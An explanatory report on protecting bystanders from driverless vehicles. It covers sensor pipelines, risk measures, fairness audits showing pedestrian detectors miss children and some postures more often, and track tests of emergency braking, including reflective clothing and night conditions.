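# Protecting bystanders who never consented to an AI system's deployment

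## Who the bystanders are and how a driverless vehicle detects them

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself on public streets with nobody at the wheel. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported that Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was running such a service in 14 American cities by September 2026. A mistake by the driving system can injure riders, who chose to get in, and also people walking, cycling or driving nearby. The people nearby are bystanders, meaning people exposed to a system's risk who neither use it nor agreed to its deployment.

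One Friday morning in late August 2026, Ben Fisher was crossing Sanchez Street in San Francisco with his two-year-old daughter when she fell in the crosswalk. Fisher says a Waymo car that had been waiting at a stop sign was just moving into the intersection. He rushed forward with the stroller to get between the car and his daughter, and the car stopped about 13 feet (4 metres) away. Fisher thinks she could easily have died. Waymo disputes this, according to *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell* (Maxwell, 2026), and says that its sensors had detected both pedestrians and that the car had already stopped before the stroller came in front of it. The car touched nobody, so the event will not appear in crash counts. Waymo owns the sensor logs that could settle the disagreement.

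Whoever licenses such cars faces three questions about people like Fisher's daughter. How should they measure the risk to her, including in encounters that end without a collision? How should engineers represent her in vehicle tests, given that a toddler on the ground looks little like an adult walking upright? And how much should her safety count in deciding whether to approve a system that first benefits its riders and operator?

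### Passengers and bystanders

Bystanders include pedestrians, wheelchair users and road workers. *Autonomous vehicles and the ethical tension between occupant and non-occupant safety* (Borenstein, Herkert and Miller, 2020) counts cyclists, skateboarders and people in other vehicles as "non-occupants". Most of these people are vulnerable road users, which means that they have no vehicle body around them, while drivers of other cars have that protection as well as airbags.

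Other drivers can be harmed even when the robotaxi does not hit them. Maxwell also mentions an empty Waymo car in Denver that stopped suddenly in the middle of the street, after which three human-driven vehicles collided in a chain. Police did not hold the Waymo at fault and cited one of the drivers for following too closely. Waymo's published comparison with human drivers leaves out crashes in which nothing touches the robotaxi, because police data on human drivers also omit vehicles that nothing touched.

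Passengers agree to a contract before riding in a driverless car. Under Waymo's terms of service (2023), riders accept that the driving system "may function erratically or improperly", acknowledge that they understand the risks, and agree to take most disputes to private arbitration. Account holders must be at least 18. Under the *Liability Waiver* from Motional, another driverless car developer, riders must consent to travel in a prototype without full federal safety certification or stay out of the car. Nobody offers pedestrians that choice, and it is hard to see how anyone could. *Mutual Benefit* (Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues, 2024) points out that a company can ask each rider for informed consent, but not every member of the public whom a car might meet.

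Bystanders have one legal advantage over Waymo account holders. Cowan (2026), in *Get way more money on your Waymo cases*, a guide for injury lawyers in California, explains that an injured account holder must go to arbitration, while a pedestrian, a cyclist or the occupant of another car can sue in court if they have no Waymo account. A pedestrian who once installed the app may therefore have to argue for the right to sue in court.

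The same person can be a rider at one time and a bystander at another. Nearly half the miles that Waymo drives in California carry no passenger, according to Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Everyone the car could injure on those miles is a bystander.

### From sensor to brake

To avoid a person, a driverless car has to complete a series of steps in order, and it can fail to account for the person at any of them.

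Detection begins with sensors. A camera records colour and shape but needs light and a clear lens. Lidar times the return of laser pulses to build a three-dimensional cloud of points. Future Transport News' *Waymo begins fully autonomous operations with sixth generation driver* notes that lidar helps to pick out small objects near larger ones, such as a child beside a parked car. Radar uses radio waves to track distance and speed, even in poor weather. The current Waymo design, as Waymo (2024) described it, has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, with overlapping views up to 500 metres away. Waymo (2026) presents lidar and radar as backup for when a camera's view is limited, and a Waymo vice president quoted in Fortune (2025) calls them "an additional safety net". Tesla relies on cameras alone. The companies' descriptions of their own designs don't include how many people each design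 misses. A van at the kerb can hide a person from most of these sensors, though radar can sometimes detect a hidden object from reflections around the obstruction.

In the next step, detection, software takes the latest snapshot of sensor data (a frame) many times a second and marks each region that resembles something it has learned to recognise with a label such as "pedestrian" or "bicycle". Goedicke and colleagues describe two errors, mistaking one object for another and registering an object where there is none. The worst error for bystanders is failing to label a real person at all. Borenstein and colleagues quote the transport researcher Steven Shladover, who thought in 2017 that bicycles were probably the most difficult detection problem for these vehicles. Both sensors and software have improved since then.

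Each detection carries a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1, and engineers choose a threshold below which the system discards it. With the threshold at 0.5, the system passes a figure that scores 0.62 to the next step and discards one that scores 0.41. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would keep the second figure, but it would also let through more shadows, posters and drifting plastic bags, and each false detection can make the vehicle brake hard in front of the driver behind it. Engineers who set the threshold are therefore trading the safety of one bystander against the safety of another and the comfort of the passenger.

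Tracking links detections from one frame to the next, so that the system follows a single moving person instead of a string of unrelated boxes. This makes up for many missed detections, but the misses are not independent. The dark coat or crouched posture that defeated the detector in one frame is still there in the next, and a person can go undetected for as long as it lasts. For a detector that misses a given pedestrian in one frame out of ten, the chance of ten misses in a row is therefore higher than the one in ten billion that independence would imply. Tracking also adds a delay, because a typical tracker waits for several matching detections before it treats an object as real, and five frames at ten frames a second take half a second.

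The car must then predict where the person is going. Waymo (2021) divides its software into perception, behaviour prediction and planning, with machine-learning models in each. A common approach is to compute several possible paths for each road user and give each path a probability. A system can detect and track someone perfectly and still fail at this stage if it gives almost no weight to what the person then does, such as a toddler falling over or a road worker stepping backwards into the lane. Living Streets' *Autonomous Vehicles*, a position paper from a British charity for pedestrians, argues that anyone who looks or moves in ways that the training data did not cover can be at greater risk, and names disabled pedestrians in particular. The charity concedes that evidence on how different designs perform around pedestrians is limited.

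Last, the planner has to call for the brakes in time. The distance a car needs is

d = vt + v²/2a

where v is its speed, t the delay before the brakes bite and a the deceleration. With a delay of half a second and firm braking on a dry road (7 metres per second squared), a car at 25 mph needs about 14.5 metres. At 35 mph it needs about 25. A car that has just left a stop sign and reached 10 mph needs less than 4. The half-second that a tracker may spend on confirming a pedestrian adds another 5.6 metres at 25 mph, which can be the difference between a fright and an injury. Good detection is no help if the command never reaches the brakes, as in the Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, where the software registered the need for emergency braking but the company had disabled that function under computer control.

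### Automated driving and driver assistance

All of this describes a car with no human driver to correct it. Many more cars have software that helps a human driver, and people often cite evidence about one kind of car in arguments about the other.

The usual dividing line between driver assistance and automated driving comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body, which sorts vehicles into levels from 0 to 5. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a public handout, explains that with driver-support features, at Levels 0 to 2, the person in the seat is driving even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel, and must supervise constantly. With automated driving features, at Levels 3 to 5, that person is not driving while the feature is on, though at Level 3 the car may prompt them to take over. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation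 Systems* (2021) adds that at Levels 3 to 5 avoiding a crash is part of the system's job. Below, an "automated driving system" means software and sensors that do all of the driving within set limits, with no human expected to watch. "Driver assistance" means a system that steers or brakes while a human remains responsible for watching the road. Automatic emergency braking, common in ordinary cars, counts as driver assistance when a human is driving.

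If driver-assistance software misses a pedestrian on a crosswalk, an attentive driver may still notice them. A robotaxi has only its own system to detect them, which is one reason robotaxis tend to carry more sensors. A poor emergency-braking result in a family car is therefore weak evidence about a vehicle with four lidars, and a maker of driver assistance can't cite the safety record of Waymo's fleet as evidence that its own product is safe. Test cars with an employee at the wheel fall in between, since the software drives but the company relies on a human to catch its mistakes.

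### How to express the risk

*Miss rate* is the share of people present that a detector fails to find. If a set of street photographs contains 200 pedestrians and the detector finds 170, the miss rate is 15%. This is not the chance of a crash, because tracking may pick up a person the detector missed, and most pedestrians are not in the car's path.

The *human benchmark* is the crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads. Waymo publishes this comparison for its rider-only miles, which are driven on public roads with no human driver in the vehicle. It had driven 271.3 million of these miles by the end of June 2026. The company estimates that human drivers would have had 93 crashes that injured a pedestrian over that distance, or about one every 2.9 million miles, while its own cars had seven. The estimate assumes that humans would otherwise have driven the same miles. But an empty robotaxi's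 trip may not replace a human one, and the fair comparison for a pedestrian is then with no car at all.

*Collective risk* is the expected number of people harmed among everyone exposed. It rises as the fleet grows, even if the cars become no more dangerous. By November 2026, Waymo's cars were covering about 6 million driverless miles a week, or about 312 million a year, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. If the rate of seven crashes in 271.3 million miles holds, and each crash injures one pedestrian, the collective risk to pedestrians is about eight injuries a year.

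*Individual risk* is the chance per year that a given person is killed or injured. If those eight injuries were spread evenly over a million pedestrians (a round number, for illustration), each person's risk would be 1 in 125,000. But exposure is uneven. If 10,000 of those people live beside the busiest routes and suffer two of the eight injuries, their individual risk is 1 in 5,000. The total is still eight, so a regulator who looks only at the total will miss the higher risk to this group.

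### Why most of the evidence comes from roads

These calculations are possible because the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), requires companies to report crashes. Before 2021, the timely notice it received of such crashes was patchy and varied by manufacturer. Its 2021 standing order, last amended in 2025, covers both automated driving systems and Level 2 driver assistance, so an unsorted count of "self-driving crashes" from these reports mixes the two. The current version requires a report within five days of any crash in which someone is killed or taken to hospital, an airbag deploys, or a vulnerable road user is hit. The last condition matters most for bystanders because it applies even if the pedestrian doesn't need hospital treatment.

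Delivery robots on pavements and drones fall outside that order, and their safety is also hard to judge from short distances travelled. Pedestrian injuries are rare even with human drivers, at a benchmark rate of one per 2.9 million miles. At that rate, the expected number of injuries for a car fleet over 100,000 miles is 0.03, so a clean record over that distance could not show whether the fleet was safe or ten times as dangerous as human drivers. For pavement robots, 100,000 miles without an injury is similarly weak evidence of safety.

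## Tests of detection software on street images

Self-driving car companies keep their detectors and training data private, according to a Georgia Tech news article, so researchers there tested public detectors instead. Since 2019, several teams have run public detectors on large public collections of street photographs to find out whether the detectors miss some kinds of people more often than others. Computer scientists call this a fairness audit.

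### How an audit works

Researchers start with street images in which somebody has drawn a box around every person. They label each person by group, for instance as a child or an adult. They usually leave out people who are too small or too hidden to label reliably, so audits mostly cover the easier cases. Then they run the detector, which draws boxes of its own, and compare the two sets. To decide whether two boxes match, they divide the area the boxes share by the total area they cover. If the result is at least 0.5, the person normally counts as found.

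The miss rate for a group is

miss rate = FN / (TP + FN)

where TP (true positives) is the number of people in the group whom the detector found and FN (false negatives) is the number it missed. The difference between two groups is

gap = miss rate of group A − miss rate of group B

The fairness literature calls this gap the equal opportunity difference, because it is zero when everyone in the image has the same chance of being detected. Another common measure, the average odds difference, also compares false alarms. This measure doesn't work for pedestrian detectors, because a false alarm is a box with nobody in it and so has no age or sex.

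Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, provide the numbers for an example. They tested eight detectors on 8,311 images from four sets of European and American street photographs. The figures here come from their revised version, which appeared in a software engineering journal in 2025 as *Bias behind the wheel*. The images contain 591 people labelled as children and 19,524 labelled as adults. YOLOX, a fast general-purpose detector, missed 42.47% of the children, which works out at 251, and 12.64% of the adults, or about 2,468. The gap is

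251/591 − 2,468/19,524 = 42.5% − 12.6% = 29.8 percentage points

or, as a ratio, YOLOX missed children 3.4 times as often as adults.

### Skin tone

*Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019), the study that brought the subject into the news, tested eight public detectors on images of people with lighter and darker skin. The images came from BDD100K, a large American driving dataset. The study classed people as lighter-skinned (types 1 to 3 on the Fitzpatrick scale, which predicts how easily skin burns in the sun) or darker-skinned (types 4 to 6). Only people whose bounding box covered at least 10,000 pixels were clear enough to classify, which left 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people in the test images.

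Wilson and colleagues reported average precision rather than miss rates. This score, from 0 to 100, falls both when a detector misses people and when it draws boxes where there is nobody. When a box had to overlap the true one by 75% to count, the detectors averaged 67.1 for lighter-skinned people and 55.9 for darker-skinned people. When 50% overlap was enough, the scores were 92.0 and 91.4. So the detectors found the two groups about equally well, but drew less accurate boxes around darker-skinned people. An inaccurate box can shift the estimate of where somebody is standing, but the car would still detect the person.

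The sample was also small. The team calculated that a score based on 100 people could be off by as much as 17 points, more than the 11-point gap they found. To confirm a true gap of 5 points, they would have needed about 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned people, more than any academic driving dataset they knew of contained. They still argued that the pattern was probably real, because it recurred across models and in the larger set of training images, and persisted when they removed people who were partly hidden.

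In a later and larger audit, detectors missed lighter-skinned people slightly more often, if there was any difference. In the first version of their paper, Li and colleagues reported that detectors missed darker-skinned people 7.52 percentage points more often, and they put the finding in the original title. The revised version replaces that result with average miss rates of 30.15% for lighter-skinned people and 29.71% for darker-skinned people, a difference of 0.44 points. Three of the eight detectors missed lighter-skinned people significantly more often, by 2.2 to 3.9 points. Both versions list the same eight detectors and the same 3,513 skin-tone labels, so the change presumably comes from how the team ran or scored the detectors.

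*ICON²* (2023), a paper on methods for such audits, points out that a detector may do worse on one skin tone because of the skin tone itself, or because the photographs of those people are harder, with more crowds and more people partly hidden. Researchers can rarely separate the two causes in real images. In *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024) therefore used Carla, a driving simulator in which they could change the pedestrian and keep the weather the same. They used ten types of pedestrian and about 1,000 images per experiment, with fog from none to the simulator's maximum. They tested DETR, a newer detector based on the transformer architecture, on both the simulated images and real photographs. They report that skin tone and body size both affected detection, depending on how the groups were distributed in the scene. This is in some tension with the near-zero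 average gap in the revised figures from Li and colleagues, though simulated people and fog only approximate real ones. Evidence is mixed on whether public detectors generally miss darker-skinned pedestrians more often.

### Children

The finding about children has held up much better. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019) used published results from 33 detection methods on a set of urban photographs showing 589 people, 7% of them children. Twenty-seven of the methods missed children more often than adults, including all of the 24 most accurate. The gap averaged about 4 percentage points across all the methods and 7 across the best 24. (The paper prints these as "0.04 percentage points" and 0.07, but they are proportions.) The photographs showed only about 41 children, Brandão did the labelling alone, and most of the methods predate the neural networks now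 in use, so at the time the result was better taken as a warning than as a precise estimate.

Li and colleagues found a larger gap in images taken from vehicles, which included 591 children. On average, the eight detectors missed 43.89% of children and 23.75% of adults. The paper's figure of "20.14% higher" is the difference in percentage points; in relative terms, the miss rate for children was 85% higher. Each detector missed children significantly more often overall, and the gap was significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. To check whether the large number of adults had distorted the result, the team randomly cut the adults to a fifth of their number, and the gap hardly changed.

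| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 20.8 | 5.0 |
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% | 29.8 | 3.4 |
| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% | 12.7 | 1.3 |
| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% | 16.6 | 1.4 |
| Average of all eight | 23.8% | 43.9% | 20.1 | 1.8 |

*Miss rates by age for four of the eight detectors, from Li and colleagues.*

The table also shows why a gap should never be read alone. PRNet misses more than twice as many children as Faster R-CNN, yet it looks fairer because its gap is smaller and its ratio is much smaller. A developer who chose the detector with the smallest gap would pick CSP, which misses half of the children. In Brandão's study, too, the most accurate method had a very large gap between children and adults but still found children more often than the next-best method did. For a child in the road, the miss rate for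 children matters most. The gap is mainly useful for noticing that an average over all pedestrians, nearly all of them adults, hides a poor result for children.

Why do detectors miss children? Part of the answer is size. Li and colleagues compared the boxes of missed and detected people and found that missed people tend to have smaller boxes, as children do. The geometry is simple: a person's height in the image is proportional to their real height divided by their distance from the camera. A child 1.1 metres tall at 16 metres therefore looks about as tall as a 1.75-metre adult at 25 metres. If a detector needs a certain number of pixels and first picks up the adult at 25 metres, it picks up the child at 16, which is barely more than the 14.5 metres that a car at 25 mph needs to stop. (These distances are only for illustration, and good detectors work from much further away.)

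Brandão suggested two other causes. Children appear less often in training images, partly because they are at school when the cameras are out. They also run, play and bend down more than adults. More training images of children might correct for both causes, but not for children's smaller size. A sharper camera or a lower speed would help with that.

### Darkness and posture

In the daytime images that Li and colleagues used, the eight detectors missed about 17% of women and about the same share of men. At night they missed 36.57% of women and 33.20% of men, a gap of 3.37 points, and six of the eight missed women at a significantly higher rate. Across all the images the gap was 1.19 points and not significant, so an audit that pooled day and night would not have found the nighttime gap.

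The detectors' average miss rate was higher at night than by day, doubling from 18.8% to 37.7% for adults and rising from 41.3% to 63.2% for children. The night figure for children is based on only about 70 children, which gives a single detector's miss rate a margin of error of roughly 11 percentage points either way. Most of the night images also come from a different collection than the day images, so lighting was not the only difference between them.

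Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, looked at posture in 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities, far more people than in any of the earlier audits. The dataset already recorded the position of 17 joints for each person and the direction the body was facing, so the team could compute the labels instead of assigning them by hand.

At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the eight detectors missed 22.5% of people on average. They missed people seen from the side 3.0 percentage points more often than people facing the car and 6.3 points more often than people with their backs to it. The side view is the most important because a car's camera records it when someone crosses in front of the car. The detectors also missed people standing with their legs together 6.8 points more often than people in mid-stride, and people with straight arms 4.9 points more often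 than people with a bent elbow. The miss rate rose most, by about 21 points, when an ankle, knee or hip was out of view, as happens behind a parked car. It rose by 12 points when an arm or shoulder was hidden and by 5 when part of the head was.

With so many people in the sample, even a trivial gap passes a test of statistical significance. Khoshkdahan and colleagues therefore also report Cohen's h, a measure of the size of a difference that does not depend on the number of people:

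h = 2 (arcsin √m₁ − arcsin √m₂)

where m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates. They treat 0.2 as the start of a medium effect. The average for side against front is 0.07 and for side against back 0.15, both small. For a hidden ankle or knee it is about 0.55. The direction of each gap stayed the same when the team kept only the figures taller than 110 pixels, so people far from the camera do not explain the results.

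The confidence threshold also affects the results. One detector, F2DNet, missed 3.6% of people when the team kept every detection and 39.5% when they discarded those scoring below 0.75. Between thresholds of 0.25 and 0.75, its miss-rate gap against people standing still grew from 2.9 to 10.8 percentage points. Raising the threshold to prevent needless braking can therefore make the detector less even-handed, even if the detection software stays the same. This is why Pathiraja and colleagues propose comparing the average confidence of correct detections between groups, in addition to miss rates. If a detector finds two groups equally often but gives one of them lower scores, it will start to miss that group first as the threshold rises.

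None of these audits labelled clothing, such as reflective jackets.

### Wheelchair users and cyclists

There is hardly any labelled data for auditing how well detectors find people with mobility aids. Li and colleagues left disability out because they could not identify it consistently in images from vehicles. Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026), in *PMMA*, compared the best-known driving datasets, including KITTI, Cityscapes, nuScenes and Waymo's, and report that none of them distinguishes pedestrians with mobility aids from those without. Wheelchair users may well appear in these images, but without labels nobody can compute a miss rate for them, and a detector that misses every wheelchair user can still get an excellent score for pedestrians overall.

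Liu and colleagues built a dataset of more than 28,000 images of people walking, using canes and walkers, sitting in wheelchairs and pushing wheelchairs. They trained seven detectors on it, and the best reached an average precision of 49.5 out of 100. Detectors lost points for putting people in the wrong category as well as for missing them, so the score doesn't mean that the best one missed half the people. Mistaking a cane user for somebody without a cane, for example, may matter little if a car brakes for both. The setting also differs from real traffic. The people were graduate students acting as wheelchair and cane users in a university car park in Montréal, filmed from a pole four metres high.

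For *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions*, Ni, Kühnel and Jiang (2025) collected 11,196 heat-camera images at a junction in all four seasons, with separate labels for people with wheelchairs, crutches, walking sticks, wheeled walkers and canes for the blind. The cameras are fixed to poles because they are meant to give these people a longer green light. People with mobility aids are still rare in the images compared with other pedestrians, so a detector has few examples to learn from. Some of them are already at greater risk in traffic, since Ni and colleagues cite a death rate in car crashes 36% higher for wheelchair users than for standing pedestrians.

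Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification*, also say there are few mobility-aid datasets. They used their own set of 467 photographs to test whether software can tell a manual wheelchair from a powered one, so that a driverless vehicle can prepare to take the passenger on board. The best model got 92% right. This helps wheelchair users as passengers but doesn't show whether a car would detect them on a crossing. The team also excluded 116 candidate photographs because they showed children. Researchers have good reasons to keep children's pictures out of public datasets, and Brandão mentions legal protections against photographing them in some countries. But children in wheelchairs are then likely to be missing from test images both because they are children and because few images show wheelchair users.

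Cyclists are better covered, because the large driving datasets label them as a separate class, which lets developers measure how often a detector finds them. But the audits described above compare only groups of pedestrians, so they don't report a miss rate for cyclists or any differences among cyclists, such as between a child on a small bicycle and an adult on a large one.

### Attempts to close the gaps

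Several teams have tried to make detectors perform more equally across groups, with mixed results. Wilson and colleagues changed the training so that errors on darker-skinned people counted three times as much. Under the strict 75% overlap rule, the score rose from 53.5 to 58.3 for darker-skinned people and from 59.8 to 63.4 for lighter-skinned people. The gap shrank only from 6.3 points to 5.1, a change within the variation between training runs.

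Khoshkdahan and colleagues further trained YOLOv12-S, a small general-purpose detector, on images of pedestrians. As they report, this reduced bias for most attributes. At a threshold of 0.75, the gap against people standing still fell from 12.6 points to 6.8. But the gap between people seen from the side, as when crossing the road, and people seen from behind grew from 7.7 points to 11.5.

Synthetic images could help make up for a shortage of real ones. In *WheelPose*, Huang, Ghahremani and colleagues (2024) used a game engine to generate sets of 70,000 images of wheelchair users, with random backgrounds, lighting and postures, and asked human evaluators to check that the movements were realistic. Further training on these images improved detection of wheelchair users and estimates of their posture. The work was not about traffic, and the generated people all have four limbs, so it would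 not help with wheelchair users who have lost a leg.

Adding training examples can also backfire. *Data Representativeness in Accessibility Datasets* (Kamikubo, Wang and colleagues, 2022) recounts an experiment by Jutta Treviranus, who works on inclusive design. In a simulation, she found that models for driverless vehicles would run over a person who propelled a wheelchair backwards. After developers added training examples of people in wheelchairs, the models made the same mistake with higher confidence. Treviranus suspected that moving backwards was still too unusual. Most of the new examples presumably showed people rolling forwards, which would have made the models more certain about where a wheelchair was heading. The number of wheelchair users in the training data is therefore poor evidence that a car is safe for them, and showing that it is safe requires testing it on people who move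 in the unusual way.

### From a missed frame to a crash

The main objection to all of these audits is that they test public research detectors on single photographs, and no robotaxi drives that way. Brandão raised it against his own results, noting that driverless cars usually have lidar and record the same pedestrian in many images as they approach. The companies' detectors were probably also trained on far more data. How much these differences weaken the findings depends on why a detector misses people.

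Repeated frames help less than they might, because misses in successive frames are not independent. If a detector misses 40% of children in single frames and gets ten frames of each child, the share who go undetected in all ten could be anywhere from 0.01% to 40%, and nobody can calculate it from separate photographs. An audit would have to follow individuals through video from a moving car and count those the system detected too late for the car to brake. Liu and colleagues took their images from video and found little difference between the three tracking programs they tested on them, but their camera was stationary.

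Extra sensors should reduce some detection gaps more than others. Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness and skin colour should affect it much less. But a child who is 63% as tall and as wide as an adult reflects only about 40% as many laser pulses at the same distance, and a parked car that hides someone's legs from a camera also hides them from lidar. In a robotaxi with lidar, the detection gap between adults and children should therefore shrink but not vanish, and the gap between men and women at night should shrink more. These expectations are inferred from geometry, not measured on any vehicle in service. Brandão notes that lidar data may have their own biases, which need to be investigated.

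The objection is weaker for cars that rely on cameras alone, including many with driver assistance. Newer detectors are also not always fairer. The larger YOLOv12 model that Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested dates from 2025, and at a threshold of 0.25 its gap against people standing still was 12.1 points, compared with an average of 6.8 for all eight detectors.

These miss rates are not crash probabilities, because another sensor or the pedestrian's own caution may still prevent a crash. Research detectors miss children 85% more often than adults, but that does not mean a driverless car is 85% more likely to hit a child. Waymo's low count of crashes that injured pedestrians, seven in 271.3 million miles, suggests that single-frame miss rates of 20% or 40% do not carry over directly to traffic.

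But crash counts this small can't settle whether children are at greater risk either. Suppose one in ten pedestrians Waymo's cars encounter is a child. If everyone faced equal risk, the expected number of crashes involving a child would be about 0.7 out of seven. If each child faced twice the risk, it would be about 1.3. Seven crashes are too few to distinguish between these two cases. A company could find out much sooner by running the same kind of audit on its own recordings, using all its sensors and labelling the children and wheelchair users.

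## Track tests with dummies, and who the dummies represent

Testing a detector on photographs can show whether it finds a child, but not whether the car then stops in time. To test the stopping, engineers drive a real car at a dummy on a closed track without touching the brake pedal. Most published tests of this kind cover automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars, not robotaxis. Regulators and rating bodies rely on these tests, and someone has to decide which people the dummies should resemble.

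### How a track test works

US regulations, reproduced by CustomsMobile, specify two pedestrian dummies, one adult and one child. Each must look like a person and reflect about as much radar energy as a person. A moving platform carries the dummy across or along the track while the dummy's legs swing.

The tester drives the car in a straight line at a steady speed. In the federal procedure, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, the measured part of the run begins four seconds before the car would reach the dummy, which is 44 metres away at 40 km/h (25 mph). The tester times the platform so that a chosen point on the car's front would hit the dummy if the car didn't brake. When the system warns or starts to brake, the tester releases the accelerator and does nothing else.

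The point along the car's front where the dummy would be hit affects how hard the test is. If the car is 1.9 metres wide, a dummy walking at 5 km/h takes about 0.7 seconds to get from the edge of the car's path to the middle, and half that to get a quarter of the way across. The system therefore has less time to react when the impact point is at the quarter mark.

Testers must also choose what counts as success. Under the federal standard, the car must not touch the dummy. Researchers often report the reduction in speed instead, which gives some credit for a slower impact. A car that slows from 25 mph to 17.5 mph still hits the pedestrian, but with about half the energy.

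### Clothing and darkness

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund, used such tests to find out whether pedestrians' clothing affects crash prevention systems. Its *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) describes night-time runs at 25 mph with three 2023 car models. An adult dummy crossed in front of each car in one of four outfits: all black, all white, black with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, or black trousers with a reflective jacket. The crosswalk was unlit, lit at 10 lux, or lit at the 20 lux that federal guidance recommends.

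| Car | Crosswalk lighting | Black | White | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | 10 lux | 9% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| | 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% |
| | 10 lux | 31% | 33% | 58% | 0% |
| | 20 lux | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |
| Subaru Forester | None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
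| | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

*Average reduction in speed from 25 mph with low-beam headlights, from IIHS.*

The Honda hit the dummy in 84% of its runs and the Mazda in 88%. Neither slowed at all when the dummy wore reflective strips, however bright the crosswalk was. The Subaru hit the dummy only once, when the dummy wore the strips under 10 lux of light, and it had slowed by more than 80% before the impact.

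Reflective strips on moving limbs help human drivers recognise a walking person quickly. David Kidd, who wrote the study, thinks the strips probably interfered with the sensors, but IIHS does not know why. The strips were arranged like those on road workers' clothing, though real workwear is usually bright orange or yellow, so the result for workers could differ.

The percentages for the Honda and the Mazda are consistent with 25 runs per car, or about two for each combination of clothing and light. With so few runs, some of the odd differences may be due to chance, such as the Honda doing better for a white outfit under 10 lux than under 20. The result for the strips is harder to attribute to chance, because two cars from different makers did not slow at any of the three light levels.

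IIHS dresses the dummies in black shirts and blue trousers for its standard rating test. The Honda had earned "advanced", the second-highest rating, in the night-time version. That rating, earned with one outfit, was therefore a poor guide to how the same model would respond to someone dressed differently.

Earlier IIHS research on real crashes found that pedestrian emergency braking cut pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but had a negligible effect on dark roads. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) reports that 77% of US pedestrian deaths happen in the dark, compared with about half of pedestrian injuries. Some of those deaths happen on lit streets, where the braking may work better, but a 27% cut in crashes still probably means a smaller cut in deaths.

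Headlights are part of the reason automatic braking protects pedestrians less well in the dark. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* describes track tests of eight small SUVs in full darkness, each tested on both high and low beams. With the dummy in black and no other lighting, the Honda slowed by 40% on high beams and not at all on low beams. Most drivers rarely use their high beams, so the low-beam results are closer to what a pedestrian can expect. In IIHS observations that NHTSA cites, only 18% of drivers with no other vehicle nearby had their high beams on, and at one unlit urban site fewer than 1% did.

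AAA, an American motoring association, has since found clear progress at night. AASHTO Journal's *AAA* summarises tests in which four vehicles approached a robotic adult at 25 mph, by day and by night. The night-time avoidance rate rose from zero in 2019 to 60% in 2025, though the cars still failed to avoid the pedestrian in 40% of night-time cases. Because the tests covered only four vehicles, they are better evidence that the technology can work in the dark than that it does in the average new car.

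AAA also dressed its dummy in the high-visibility clothing that roadside assistance crews wear. At night, the clothing's effect ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. Two laboratories have now found that clothing meant to protect people can make some cars less likely to brake for them. Drivers struck and killed an average of 23 roadside assistance workers a year between 2020 and 2024, according to AASHTO Journal. Tow-truck operators still need the jacket, because most approaching cars depend on a human driver who has to see it.

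### The American standard

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127) will require all new cars and light trucks to have automatic emergency braking that also works for pedestrians. Congress ordered a braking rule in 2021, and NHTSA issued this one in May 2024. The agency expects that each year it will save at least 362 lives and prevent or lessen 24,321 injuries, among people in other vehicles as well as pedestrians.

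Consumer ratings had persuaded manufacturers to fit braking that avoids the car in front, which protects the buyer. NHTSA doubted that ratings would work as quickly for pedestrian braking, because it protects someone outside the car, and this was part of the agency's case for a legal requirement. The standard also forbids manufacturers to give ordinary drivers a switch just for turning the system off. Such a switch would let drivers decline the protection on the pedestrian's behalf.

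The standard contains six pedestrian scenarios.

| Dummy | What it does | Car's speed | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Walks from the right to the quarter mark | 10–60 km/h | Day |
| Adult | Walks from the right to the middle | 10–60 km/h | Day, low beams, high beams |
| Adult | Runs from the left to the middle | 10–60 km/h | Day |
| Child | Comes out from behind parked cars on the right | 10–50 km/h | Day |
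| Adult | Stands still with its back to the car | 10–55 km/h | Day, low beams, high beams |
| Adult | Walks along the road, away from the car | 10–65 km/h | Day, low beams, high beams |

*Pedestrian tests in FMVSS 127, from eCFR. The walking dummies and the child move at 5 km/h and the running adult at 8 km/h.*

Counting each light condition separately, there are 12 tests, half of them in the dark, and they are demanding for current cars. When NHTSA ran the night tests on six 2023 models with low beams, four avoided the adult crossing from the right, three avoided the adult standing still and only one avoided the adult walking along the road. With high beams, five avoided the crossing adult, six the standing adult and four the adult walking along the road.

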